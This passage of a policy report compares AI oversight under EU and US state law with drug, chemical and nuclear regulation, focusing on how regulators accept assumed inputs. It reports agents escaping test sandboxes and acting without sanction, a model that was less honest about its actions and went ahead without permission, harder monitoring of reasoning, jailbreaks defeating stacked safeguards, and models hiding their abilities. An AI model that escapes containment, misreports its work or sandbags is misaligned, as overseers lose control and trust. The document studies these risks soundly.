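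By 9 November, the companies had replied to the August requests and the AI Office was analysing the answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November, the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked full information, and had learned of some cases from the press. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission wanted to know which models were responsible and how the companies had corrected their practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the questions covered changes to risk assessments and reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

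KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* dates the replies to 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

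As of early December 2026, there was therefore no published decision on whether a gap disclosed in a Model Report was acceptable. Formal proceedings might produce the first one, but they would probably focus on the incidents, and the Commission could close them by accepting commitments.

### When a test environment was not isolated

The incidents are relevant to the common assumption that a model under test cannot reach real systems. KultureGeek reports that a configuration error at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, gave the model internet access when it should have been in a simulation. The OpenAI agents exploited an unknown flaw in internal software. Public testers have made the same mistake. Wright reports that in July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute, including an attempted attack on a real open-source project. The institute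 contained the incident within about an hour.

If a report states only that "tests ran in an isolated environment", readers cannot tell whether anyone checked the isolation. A better entry would identify who tried to escape the environment, what tools they used, and how the developer would detect traffic to the outside. Any such traffic would show that the environment was not isolated. The Commission's question about how companies changed their risk assessments could elicit this information, because a company that now considers escape possible has to estimate its probability or explain why the risk can still be ignored.

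The companies may dispute whether the Act applies. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers therefore think it doesn't cover testing. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, also reports that legal experts doubt how far the EU's powers extend. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use, so a provider whose model is already on the market has a weaker case for ignoring what happens in further tests.

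According to a Commission official in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they will apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Under this interpretation, the AI Office could examine the assumption that a model is isolated only after that assumption had failed. Bloomberg's sources suggest a broader reading, in which the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A court may have to decide between these readings.

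### What the AI Office can see

The AI Office can see more than the public about the models it oversees. Under the Code, it receives the largely unredacted Model Report and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and it can request more.

Samples can reveal faults that a score doesn't show, such as a model stopping early because a tool crashed. But five samples are too few to find most faults. If a fault affects 10% of attempts, five random samples have a 41% chance of including at least one affected attempt. The AI Office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance, and 149 if the fault affected only 2% of attempts.

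Providers must also include available reports from independent external evaluators. In October, the AI Office presented a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, which it had discussed with experts in July. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* explains that evaluators need relevant expertise and must be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. A good score would make a test result more credible, but it would not show that the evaluator had examined the most important inputs. For example, a laboratory with excellent biologists might never see the provider's estimate of the number of attackers.

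An embedded evaluator could find out who decided to use the median and whether anyone objected. Embedded evaluators are outside experts with employee-like access to a provider's models, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office has scheduled a workshop on the approach for January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, asks when a provider may redact or delay an evaluator's findings, and whether reports could indicate if redacted material affects the conclusions. The redactions in METR's study of research at Anthropic show why this matters. Martino Lena mentions a further proposal from Hungary to place the EU's own safety teams inside the companies.

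The Commission had difficulty getting access to the models themselves before the AI Office gained its powers. In May 2026, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. At that point, only the UK institute had been able to test Mythos directly. Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe that Virkkunen said access would become mandatory from August where necessary.

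Even with the new power, another government's export controls could still delay testing. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* attributes a months-long delay in the EU's testing of Mythos to US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access, but its position would be much weaker if the provider's own government had forbidden that access.

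The AI Office also has few people for this work. Pisonero Hernández reported in June that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. If all 40 reviewed only the ten or so companies that received the safety questions, each company would have about four reviewers, and a single system card can exceed 200 pages. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people as enforcement began. But The New Indian Express gives a total of only about 125 in October, so these counts probably cover different groups of staff.

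People outside the AI Office can help it decide where to look. Help Net Security describes an anonymous tool through which employees and contractors can report violations. Someone who knew that the provider had left out two estimates could tell the AI Office which record to request. Companies that build products on another provider's model can also file complaints, although they are more likely to notice unexpected model behavior than an expert estimate that is too low. AP reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff. Mondaq describes that power only for certain AI systems, so it may not extend to an inquiry into a model alone.

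The Commission has also recruited a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It says their tasks include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks and advising on evaluation methods. According to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can approve an alert, which allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model and request measures. The panel could be especially useful when new research undermines a proxy that several providers use, because its members may recognise the problem before any provider reports it. It is less likely to know about an assumption that appears only in one company's confidential report.

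In an open letter that Uuk describes, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argue that the EU depends too much on providers' own declarations. They urge EU leaders to build the capacity to verify these claims, including those about computing power and evaluation results. Verification would catch false measurements, but an assumed value has to be checked differently, for example by asking a second group of experts for an estimate without showing them the provider's figure.

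### A public taxonomy of safety choices

In November 2026, Martino Lena proposed that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's development at which a provider has to make a value judgement. Providers would record what they chose at each point and on what principles. The AI Office could then see which choices are common and ask providers that made unusual ones to explain them. Lena wants the next revision of the Code to include this proposal.

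One of her examples concerns tests of what GPT-6 Astra can do. When the model refused a task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because the model might have been able but unwilling to do the task. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, refuses 25 and fails 35. Its score is 65% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 53% if the testers leave them out. If the threshold is 50%, the model crosses it unless refusals count as failures. OpenAI's choice is the least likely to miss a dangerous capability. Another provider could choose differently, and its lower score would look like a difference between the models.

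Her second example is OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though monitoring its reasoning had become harder and less reliable. According to Martino Lena, the company treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. She argues that better science alone cannot settle such choices, because they also depend on what people consider harmful or adequate. This is true of deciding how much loss of monitoring is acceptable, but whether the model is aligned enough to make up for that loss is at least partly a factual question. A taxonomy should not encourage providers to present weak evidence as a matter of values.

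The same distinction limits what the proposal would reveal about the cyberattack report. It would show that the provider chose the median over the highest estimate, which is a choice about how cautious to be, but not that the specialists had misjudged attackers, which is a factual error. Providers could also answer every item with standard phrases. Adding the switching value to each entry would make this harder, because the AI Office could then see which choices affect the conclusion.

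### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. A developer with yearly revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the role of outside evaluators. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so attacks that cause $7.2 million of damage a year would fall outside the definition.

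Suppose instead that the seven specialists had estimated the chance of such a catastrophe, and that the developer had again used the median. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A poor assumption does not by itself breach this ban if the developer discloses it. If the developer published all seven estimates and explained why it chose the median, its statement would probably not be misleading, even if the median later proved far too low. A statement that its experts agreed the risk was low would be much more likely to breach the ban.

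The law also requires a large developer to follow its own framework. If the framework promises to use the highest expert estimate, using the median is a violation even if the developer discloses it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements. A developer that honestly discloses a weak assumption has not made a false statement. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also included a ban, removed by later amendments, on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that ban, a court could have considered whether the risk was unreasonable despite full disclosure.

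Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. The auditor judges whether a developer follows its framework, so a disclosed but poor assumption counts against the developer only if it conflicts with a commitment in the framework. A developer could therefore pass with a poor method if the auditor confirmed that the seven specialists existed, that the developer recorded their answers correctly and that it used the method it had announced.

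### Substance, honesty and adherence

The EU and the three states thus rely on different forms of control. The table applies each to three versions of the same report.

| What the developer did | Authority judging substance | Ban on misleading statements | Auditor judging adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the median and published all seven estimates | Possible breach if the assessment was inadequate | Probably no breach | No objection if the framework allows the median |
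| Used the median and hid the two highest estimates | Breach if the authority had asked for them, and possibly even if not | Probable breach if they could change the conclusion | Objection only if the framework requires disclosure |
| Promised to use the highest estimate, then used the median | Possible breach | Breach if the developer claimed to have kept its promise | Objection |

Only an authority that judges substance can reject the honest report in the first row, and to do so fairly, it needs a view of what a reasonable assumption would have been. The seven experts' estimates ranged from 5% to 15%, so the AI Office could not simply declare 8% wrong. It could more easily object that the provider did not add safeguards or look for further evidence, even though two of the seven experts gave estimates above the switching value. Because that objection concerns how the provider handled the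 uncertainty, staff could defend it in court without better data on attackers.

A ban on misleading statements requires less expertise, because investigators can compare what a developer published with what it knew. But it gives developers a reason to make vaguer claims, since "moderate risk" is harder to prove false than "all our experts expect less than 10%". The ban therefore works best alongside a duty to publish specific information. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, but not ranges or switching values.

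Audits can take place regularly, without an incident or suspicion to prompt them. Their weakness is that the developer writes the standard and has an incentive to keep it vague. A framework that promises only to "consider expert opinion" would be almost impossible to violate, and a more specific one exposes the developer to more objections. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by specifying what a framework must contain, including how the developer deals with experts who disagree.

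The UK's AI Security Institute has none of these powers. It tests models and publishes its findings, but it cannot refuse a model or compel a developer to provide one. Its tests can still expose a poor assumption about a model's abilities. In spring 2026 it had better access to Mythos than the EU did, but such access depends on the developer's consent. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release.

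## How drug, chemical and nuclear regulators accept unmeasured inputs

Regulators in older fields have written rules for when to accept an unmeasured input. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some drugs based on proxy measurements, chemical regulators extrapolate from animals to people, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts risk estimates that contain assumed values.

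### Drugs approved on a proxy

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as tumour size, that stands in for an outcome that matters to patients, such as survival. For most drugs, FDA requires trials that measure the outcome itself or a validated surrogate. Accelerated approval is an exception for serious or life-threatening conditions. According to FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), the law requires the drug to affect a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The same test applies to an intermediate clinical endpoint, an outcome that doctors can observe before death or irreversible illness. FDA also considers how severe and rare the condition is and whether other treatments exist.

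FDA has not translated "reasonably likely" into a probability. Ropes & Gray's *Anything Worth Doing Is Worth Doing Right* (2024), a law firm's commentary on an earlier draft guidance, explains that FDA judges each case separately, on evidence such as whether the same surrogate has predicted benefit with another drug. The industry body PhRMA called this an "uncertain standard", according to Citeline's *Surrogate Endpoint ‘Reasonably Likely’ Decision Process An ‘Uncertain Standard,’ Industry Says*. The consumer group Public Citizen wants a stricter standard that would require researchers to validate every surrogate and publish the evidence in a peer-reviewed journal. That would remove much of the difference between accelerated and ordinary approval, which already accepts validated surrogates.

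FDA can accept this uncertainty because the company must run a confirmatory trial that measures the benefit. Some companies started these trials late or let them stall, so Congress gave FDA the power to require that a trial be under way before approval, and FDA generally intends to use that power. A trial counts as under way if it has a realistic completion date, has made enough progress and has begun enrolling participants. The company reports on the trial about every 180 days, and FDA can withdraw approval through an expedited procedure if the company does not pursue the trial diligently. For cancer drugs, the median time from accelerated approval to confirmed benefit is about three years.

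According to FDA draft guidance quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, accelerated approval is inappropriate where an adequate confirmatory trial would be infeasible.

### A benefit that did not hold up

In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth in women who had already given birth prematurely. The approval relied on an intermediate clinical endpoint, a reduction in births before 37 weeks, to predict better health in newborns. The table combines trial results from two medical reviews, *Current Approaches to Risk Assessment and Prevention of Preterm Birth* and *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone*.

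| | Trial before approval | Confirmatory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Women enrolled | 463 | 1,708 |
| Premature births with the drug | 36.3% | 11% |
| Premature births with a placebo | 54.9% | 11.5% |

In the first trial, the drug cut premature births by about a third and reduced some complications in newborns. In the confirmatory trial, it made almost no difference to premature births, and 5.6% of newborns in the drug group had serious health problems, compared with 5.0% in the placebo group.

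The approval had made the confirmatory trial harder. Makena had become standard care in the United States, so few American women joined a trial in which they might receive a placebo. Only 22% of participants were from the United States, while 61% were from Russia and Ukraine. The women in the confirmatory trial were also at much lower risk, as the placebo rates show. FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information* reports that further analyses found no evidence that the drug works only for women at high risk, and differences between the women in the two trials did not explain the conflicting results.

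The larger trial of Makena confirmed neither a reduction in premature births, which was the proxy, nor an improvement in newborns' health. The original result on premature births was therefore an unreliable guide, which is a separate problem from whether fewer premature births would mean healthier newborns. An authority that accepts a proxy needs someone to repeat the proxy test as well as compare the proxy with the outcome.

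Withdrawal was slow. FDA staff proposed it in 2020, and the company requested a hearing, which took place in October 2022. FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023, 12 years after granting it. Doctors and pharmacies still had a limited supply of the drug, and FDA acknowledged that some might continue to use it.

### Chemicals and the factor of 100

Toxicologists usually cannot give people increasing doses of a chemical until it harms them. They test animals instead and look for the highest dose with no observed harmful effect. Regulators then divide this dose by uncertainty factors. By default, they use a factor of 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and another factor of 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. If the no-effect dose in animals is 10 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, the acceptable human dose is

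10 ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.1 mg/kg a day

For an adult weighing 70 kg, that is 7 mg a day. The overall factor of 100 began as a judgement in the 1950s, though toxicologists have since compared it with data on many substances.

A company can replace part of a default with data. World Health Organization guidance splits the species factor into a factor of 4 for differences in how the body absorbs, processes and removes a chemical, and a factor of 2.5 for differences in how strongly the tissues react to it. The factor for human variation has two equal parts of about 3.2.

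Suppose a company shows that the same dose produces a concentration twice as high in human blood as in the animals' blood. The 2 replaces the default 4, so the species factor falls from 10 to 5 and the acceptable dose rises to 0.2 mg/kg. If the human concentration were eight times as high, the species factor would be 20 and the acceptable dose would fall to 0.05 mg/kg. The default therefore gives companies a reason to collect data mainly when they expect a favourable result, so regulators also need the power to demand data that might lower the acceptable dose.

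Regulators apply further uncertainty factors when, for example, the animal study was short or every tested dose caused harm. The combined uncertainty can become too large to express usefully as a number. A 2002 review by the US Environmental Protection Agency recommended a maximum combined factor of 3,000. Under such a limit, the regulator declines to extrapolate when the evidence is so weak that it would require a larger factor.

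### Assumptions in nuclear risk estimates

A nuclear plant's probabilistic risk assessment maps the sequences of failures that could cause an accident and estimates how often they would occur. Plant owners use it to support requests to change the plant's approved design or operation. The NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3* gives numerical guidelines for the frequency of reactor core damage and the frequency of a large release of radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby. Both frequencies stand in for the NRC's public health goals. An owner may propose using the health goals directly, but would then have to model the harm to people outside the plant, which requires further assumptions.

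| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, usually without a calculation of the plant's total frequency |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

The limits for a large early release are ten times stricter, and a request has to meet both sets. The NRC calls the boundaries "intentionally blurry" because the estimates are too approximate to decide a request on their own. The closer a result is to a boundary, the more detail the owner has to provide.

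The owner compares the mean of the estimated distribution, not the best guess, with the guidelines. The developer in the invented cyberattack example would then have to use the mean of $10.3 million, which is over its limit, instead of $7.2 million.

If an owner estimates the reliability of two pumps from the same data, an error in the data also affects both estimates. Suppose each pump's chance of failure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, an average of 1%. Multiplying the averages gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail. But if the true value is the same for both pumps, the average chance that both fail is 1.81 in 10,000, even if the failures are independent given that value. The NRC expects owners to account for this effect unless they show that it does not matter to the decision.

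*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) describes how a plant's owner identifies key assumptions. The owner lists the assumptions in the plant's risk assessment, selects those relevant to the request, and tests which of them could bring the result up to or over a guideline. Those that could are the key assumptions. If the result is already at or over a guideline, every relevant assumption is key. The NRC still listed this edition as the latest in August 2026.

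For instance, an owner might estimate that a change adds 0.8 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years, but 3 per million under a different assumption about how a pump seal fails. The assumption is key because the alternative moves the request into the middle row of the table. The owner then has to show that the plant's total core-damage frequency is low enough and justify the request despite the uncertainty about how the seal fails.

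Owners have to test only reasonable alternatives, which the NRC defines as those that the technical community broadly accepts and that have at least as sound a basis as the original assumption. NRC staff check whether the owner has identified the key assumptions and justified the result in light of them. If not, they may refuse to accept the request as one based on a risk assessment.

Some accident causes are missing from the assessment altogether. When the owner knows about an omission, it can show that even the worst credible outcome would add a negligible amount of risk. Nobody can do this for causes that are still unknown, so the NRC relies partly on safety margins, monitoring and defence in depth. Defence in depth means having several layers of protection:

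- a robust design that makes accidents less likely to start;
- systems that prevent core damage if one does;
- containment of radioactive material if the core is damaged;
- protection of the public from any release, for example by building plants away from large populations.

Newer US nuclear rules, in a copy published by Lexaris, define defence in depth as independent layers that compensate for uncertainties so that safety never depends on a single layer.

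### What the three approaches share

All three fields use versions of the same four devices.

| Device | Drugs | Chemicals | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | The endpoint is reasonably likely to predict benefit | The data are good enough to replace a default | The conclusion survives reasonable alternative assumptions |
| Conservative default | No accelerated approval without evidence on a suitable endpoint | Division by 100 | A worst credible outcome for known omissions |
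| Replacing the assumption | Compulsory confirmatory trial | Data from the company, often voluntary | Monitoring and corrective action |
| Withdrawal | Expedited withdrawal of approval | A lower limit or a ban | Rejection of the request, or an order to change or shut the plant |

These regulatory tools depend on one another. FDA can accept a proxy that is only "reasonably likely" to be right because a trial will follow and the agency can reverse its decision. An AI authority that adopted the same lenient standard without the trial or the power to withdraw approval would be taking a much larger risk than FDA does.

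### Too few failures to count

The SaferAI paper *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five fields combine probabilistic analysis, which estimates how often accidents will happen, with deterministic analysis, which checks whether a system survives a specified accident regardless of its probability. For example, an aircraft must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment during take-off.

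Fields differ in how much they rely on probabilities. Banks rely mainly on them, with fixed crisis scenarios as a backstop. The US Navy's submarine safety programme certifies a vessel only if observations, measurements or tests show that it meets the requirements. It does not certify on the basis of probabilities, because nobody can verify them. Engineers do use probabilities for new technology that lacks such evidence, for example to assess the fire risk from lithium-ion batteries.

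Touzet and colleagues argue that AI regulation should also combine the two, but explain why the deterministic part is difficult. AI models can behave in too many ways for anyone to list every possible accident, a model may find ways around a safety rule, and developers cannot safely stage a real loss of control. AI models also lack separate components that engineers can test and then combine. The paper therefore calls for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

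It also argues that for the most severe harms, the probability "must" be zero. The five fields do not support that standard. Showing that an aircraft survives one engine failure does not make a crash impossible, and a mathematical proof about an AI system would hold only under its assumptions about users and hardware.

Probabilistic limits are also hard to transfer to AI. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this directly would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure. Aircraft makers can instead combine the failure rates of parts and back-up systems. AI developers have no comparable data on how often safeguards fail against determined attackers or how often attackers would try. Cybersecurity, probably the closest of the five fields to AI misuse,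 has a similar shortage of data. Touzet and colleagues add that risk models based on past attacks soon go out of date as attackers adapt.

The NRC's method for finding key assumptions transfers better to AI because it does not require failure data. A developer can list its assumptions, test the relevant ones and explain why its conclusion still holds. The NRC's definition of a reasonable alternative is harder to apply because AI researchers broadly agree on so little. If the provider in the cyberattack example could ignore any estimate without broad support, it could dismiss the two specialists' estimates of 12% and 15%. An AI authority could instead require developers to test any alternative with a basis at least as sound as that of their own assumption, even if most experts don't accept it.

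Defence in depth is also useful without failure data, but only if the layers are independent. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous requests independently, only 0.1% get past all three. If 5% of dangerous requests use a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard, about 5.1% get through. A single jailbreak could do this if all three safeguards rely on similar language models. A developer should therefore test the safeguards together and include a different kind of protection, such as checking who can use the model.

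In principle, an authority could set a default factor, such as assuming that attackers will get 1.5 times the score that the developer's testers did unless the developer has evidence for a smaller factor. This would put a number on one part of the EU's "appropriate" safety margin. However, toxicologists could check their factors against data on many chemicals, and there is little such data for AI because few developers have published how much their scores rose on retesting. Multiplication also fails at the extremes, since a score of 80% would become 120% and a model that deliberately scored zero would still have zero. The authority would therefore need a rule, like the 3,000 limit, that stops developers from using a score to rule out danger when there are signs that the model is hiding its ability.

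### Models that change within months

Confirmatory trials for cancer drugs typically take three years, and most AI models would be obsolete before a trial that long ended. Even the three-month laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not keep pace with new models.

Confirming the proxy would make more sense than confirming each model. FDA already considers whether a surrogate has predicted benefit with other drugs. Similarly, an AI authority could accept low scores on a written biology test as provisional evidence of safety while researchers measured how much models with different scores helped novices in a laboratory. If low-scoring models did help them, the authority would stop accepting the test from any developer. The study would be large, and no developer has much reason to pay for evidence that its competitors can use, so the authority might have to require developers to fund it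 jointly.

For the worst harms, researchers could confirm only part of the chain of events leading to harm, such as whether a model helps with harmless laboratory work. FDA's rule against accelerated approval where a confirmatory trial is infeasible would exclude a claim about the whole chain. The comparison is imperfect, because a developer uses the proxy to argue that harm is unlikely, while a drug company uses it to argue that a benefit is likely. But there is a reason to demand stronger evidence from AI developers than from drug companies, because many of the people at risk from an AI-assisted attack would gain nothing from the model, while a patient who takes an unproven drug may benefit from it.

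Nuclear regulation offers a better precedent for frequent updates. The NRC judges each change by the risk it adds, but also expects the decision process to track the cumulative effect of successive changes. An AI authority could do the same when developers justify each new model by comparing it with an earlier one.

### Weights that nobody can recall

FDA could not immediately remove every dose of Makena, but the remaining supply was limited. By contrast, anyone who has downloaded or stolen a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can make more copies. An authority could order the developer to stop distributing the weights, but existing copies would keep working.

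A model that runs only on the developer's servers is much easier to withdraw than a drug, because the developer can shut it down within hours, faster than a pharmacy can return its stock. Legal procedure could still delay withdrawal. The FDA took more than two years to withdraw Makena after its staff proposed it, and many AI models would be out of use by then. An AI regulator would need the power to restrict a model temporarily while it hears the developer's objections.

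FDA can wait until after approval for some evidence, but the developer of a downloadable model would need that kind of evidence before release. The developer could first offer the model on its own servers and publish the weights only after studying how people use it. This would reveal some problems, but not what attackers could do after removing the safeguards or training the model further. The developer would have to test modified versions itself, and if its assumptions about the limits of such modification proved wrong, no authority could correct the error by withdrawing the model.

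## Tests for deciding that a disclosed gap is acceptable

Deciding whether to accept an unmeasured input involves three judgements that are easy to confuse: whether the developer disclosed the gap, whether it justified the assumption that fills the gap, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Disclosed, justified, acceptable

A developer can disclose a gap without justifying it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' safety policies, including one that openly leaves out persuasion because the capability is "not yet sufficiently understood". The graders thought that poor understanding was a reason to study the risk, not to exclude it. They would have accepted support from the scientific literature, a transparent analysis of the threat, or named outside experts who gave reasons for agreeing with the exclusion.

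A risk estimate can also be unacceptably high when its assumptions are justified. Suppose the developer in the invented cyberattack example replaces its assumed success rate of 8% with 12%, taken from a sound study of real incidents. Expected damage is then $10.8 million a year, above the $10 million limit. OpenAI had a different kind of good evidence against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes press reports that in internal tests the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without permission.

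*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains an example of treating disclosure as a reason to accept a gap. In a worked case about an AI agent that writes code, the safety argument assumes that people in the workspace follow the rules, and it leaves out deliberate misuse. The assessment calls this "acceptable at this stage, as it's been explicitly called out". But disclosing the gap gives no reason to think that people will follow the rules, or that little harm would result if they didn't.

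Four tests could help an authority get from disclosure to a decision.

### Justify or halt

Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* starts from the premise that a model's failure on tests is evidence of safety only if certain assumptions hold. Its second premise is that nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests unless the assumptions are justified. The third, left mostly implicit, is that the developer of a high-risk system carries the burden of proof.

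One paper concludes that regulators should require developers to list and justify their assumptions, publish the list where safe, and submit it to outside experts. Development should stop if the tests reveal too high a chance of danger, if the list is missing, or if the justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions must hold with very high probability.

The table lists their three assumptions for existing models and seven for future ones, and whether they thought in 2024 that a developer could justify each.

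| Models | Assumption | For misuse by people | For AI acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | Possibly | Much harder |
| Existing | A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous one | Possibly | No clear way |
| Existing | Evaluators have elicited enough of the model's ability | Possibly, with better access than attackers have | No clear way |
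| Future | Evaluators have considered every route to harm open to the next models | Not yet | Not feasible |
| Future | The proxy tasks are a good measure of precursor capabilities | As for existing models | As for existing models |
| Future | The dangerous capability cannot appear without the precursors | Not at present | Not at present |
| Future | Evaluators have elicited enough of the precursor capabilities | As for existing models | As for existing models |
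| Future | The gap between precursor and danger is long enough to act in | No | No |
| Future | Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable | Possibly, with honest reporting | Possibly, with honest reporting |
| Future | Forecasts are accurate | Not yet | Not yet |

Even the "possibly" entries describe what evaluators could achieve in principle. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) thought it extremely likely that evaluations at the time would overlook important threats or fail to draw out the model's full capabilities. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of memory flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts.

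The main objection to this rule is that it amounts to a ban. If nobody can justify an assumption, even the most careful developer has to stop, whether or not its model is dangerous.

A halt may end once the developer has better evidence. In August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while the company ran smaller-scale training and evaluations to check its safeguards and the model's behaviour. But OpenAI only had to satisfy itself, whereas Barnett and Thiergart would have outside experts apply a much stricter standard, and they know of no method that would meet it for AI acting on its own. Their rule would therefore ban some development indefinitely, so they have to argue that the possible harm is worse than the delay.

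OpenAI has since proposed looser versions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risk, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". In a later proposal, described in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, but leave open who would enforce this.

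The thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, a proxy for capability that measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without triggering the duty to prove that its safeguards work, unless the other evaluations detected the change.

### Proportionality

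Under EU law, an authority's measures must be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, apply this principle to AI evaluations. The paper grew out of workshops held by the AI Office, and several of its authors work there, though they wrote in a personal capacity. An authority could require an evaluation if it meets three conditions:

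- It is suitable, meaning that it provides enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk, and scientifically rigorous.
- It is necessary, because no other evaluation is at least as informative and less of a burden. The burden includes money, computing time and interference with the provider's business.
- It is balanced, so its burden does not clearly outweigh the value of the information.

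Mougan and colleagues compare three tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and points the model to the relevant code, so a model's failure is informative but its success is only weak evidence of risk. BountyBench is more realistic but takes more work to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most. Each test can be necessary because it is the least burdensome way to reach some level of effectiveness. A regulator might start with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if there are signs of higher risk.

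The burden also depends on the provider's size and on how much it created its own constraints. A large company that has announced a release for next week would have a weak case that it has no time to test.

For a disclosed gap, the principle suggests that an authority should stop asking for evaluations once no further evaluation would meet all three conditions. The risk may still be unacceptable at that point, and Mougan and colleagues do not claim otherwise. An authority that treated the risk as acceptable for this reason would most readily accept the dangers that are hardest to test for. For example, no reliable test exists for whether a model is hiding its abilities, so the authority would have to accept that possibility.

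EU law also contains the precautionary principle, which Mougan and colleagues think strongly favours continuing to test until evaluators are adequately confident. An authority can also require safeguards when it has no useful test to require. But there is no agreed way to measure the value of the information an evaluation provides, so the authority still has to judge when the burden is too great.

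### Conservative substitution

Where data are missing, a developer can assume the worse plausible value and apply the safeguards that match it. This makes sense if underestimating the danger would do more harm than overestimating it, the developer can tell which value is worse, and suitable safeguards exist. OpenAI was already planning in December 2025 as though new models could pose a "high" risk, according to Coulton (2025, *OpenAI*). In August 2026, it strengthened its controls when it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

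Suppose safeguards would cost $20 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. On average, applying them is cheaper if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2% ($20 million divided by $1 billion).

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that evaluation gaps create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists. A developer that treats every gap as a danger will restrict many harmless models. Worst-case values also compound. With every factor in the cyberattack example at the top of its plausible range, the damage is

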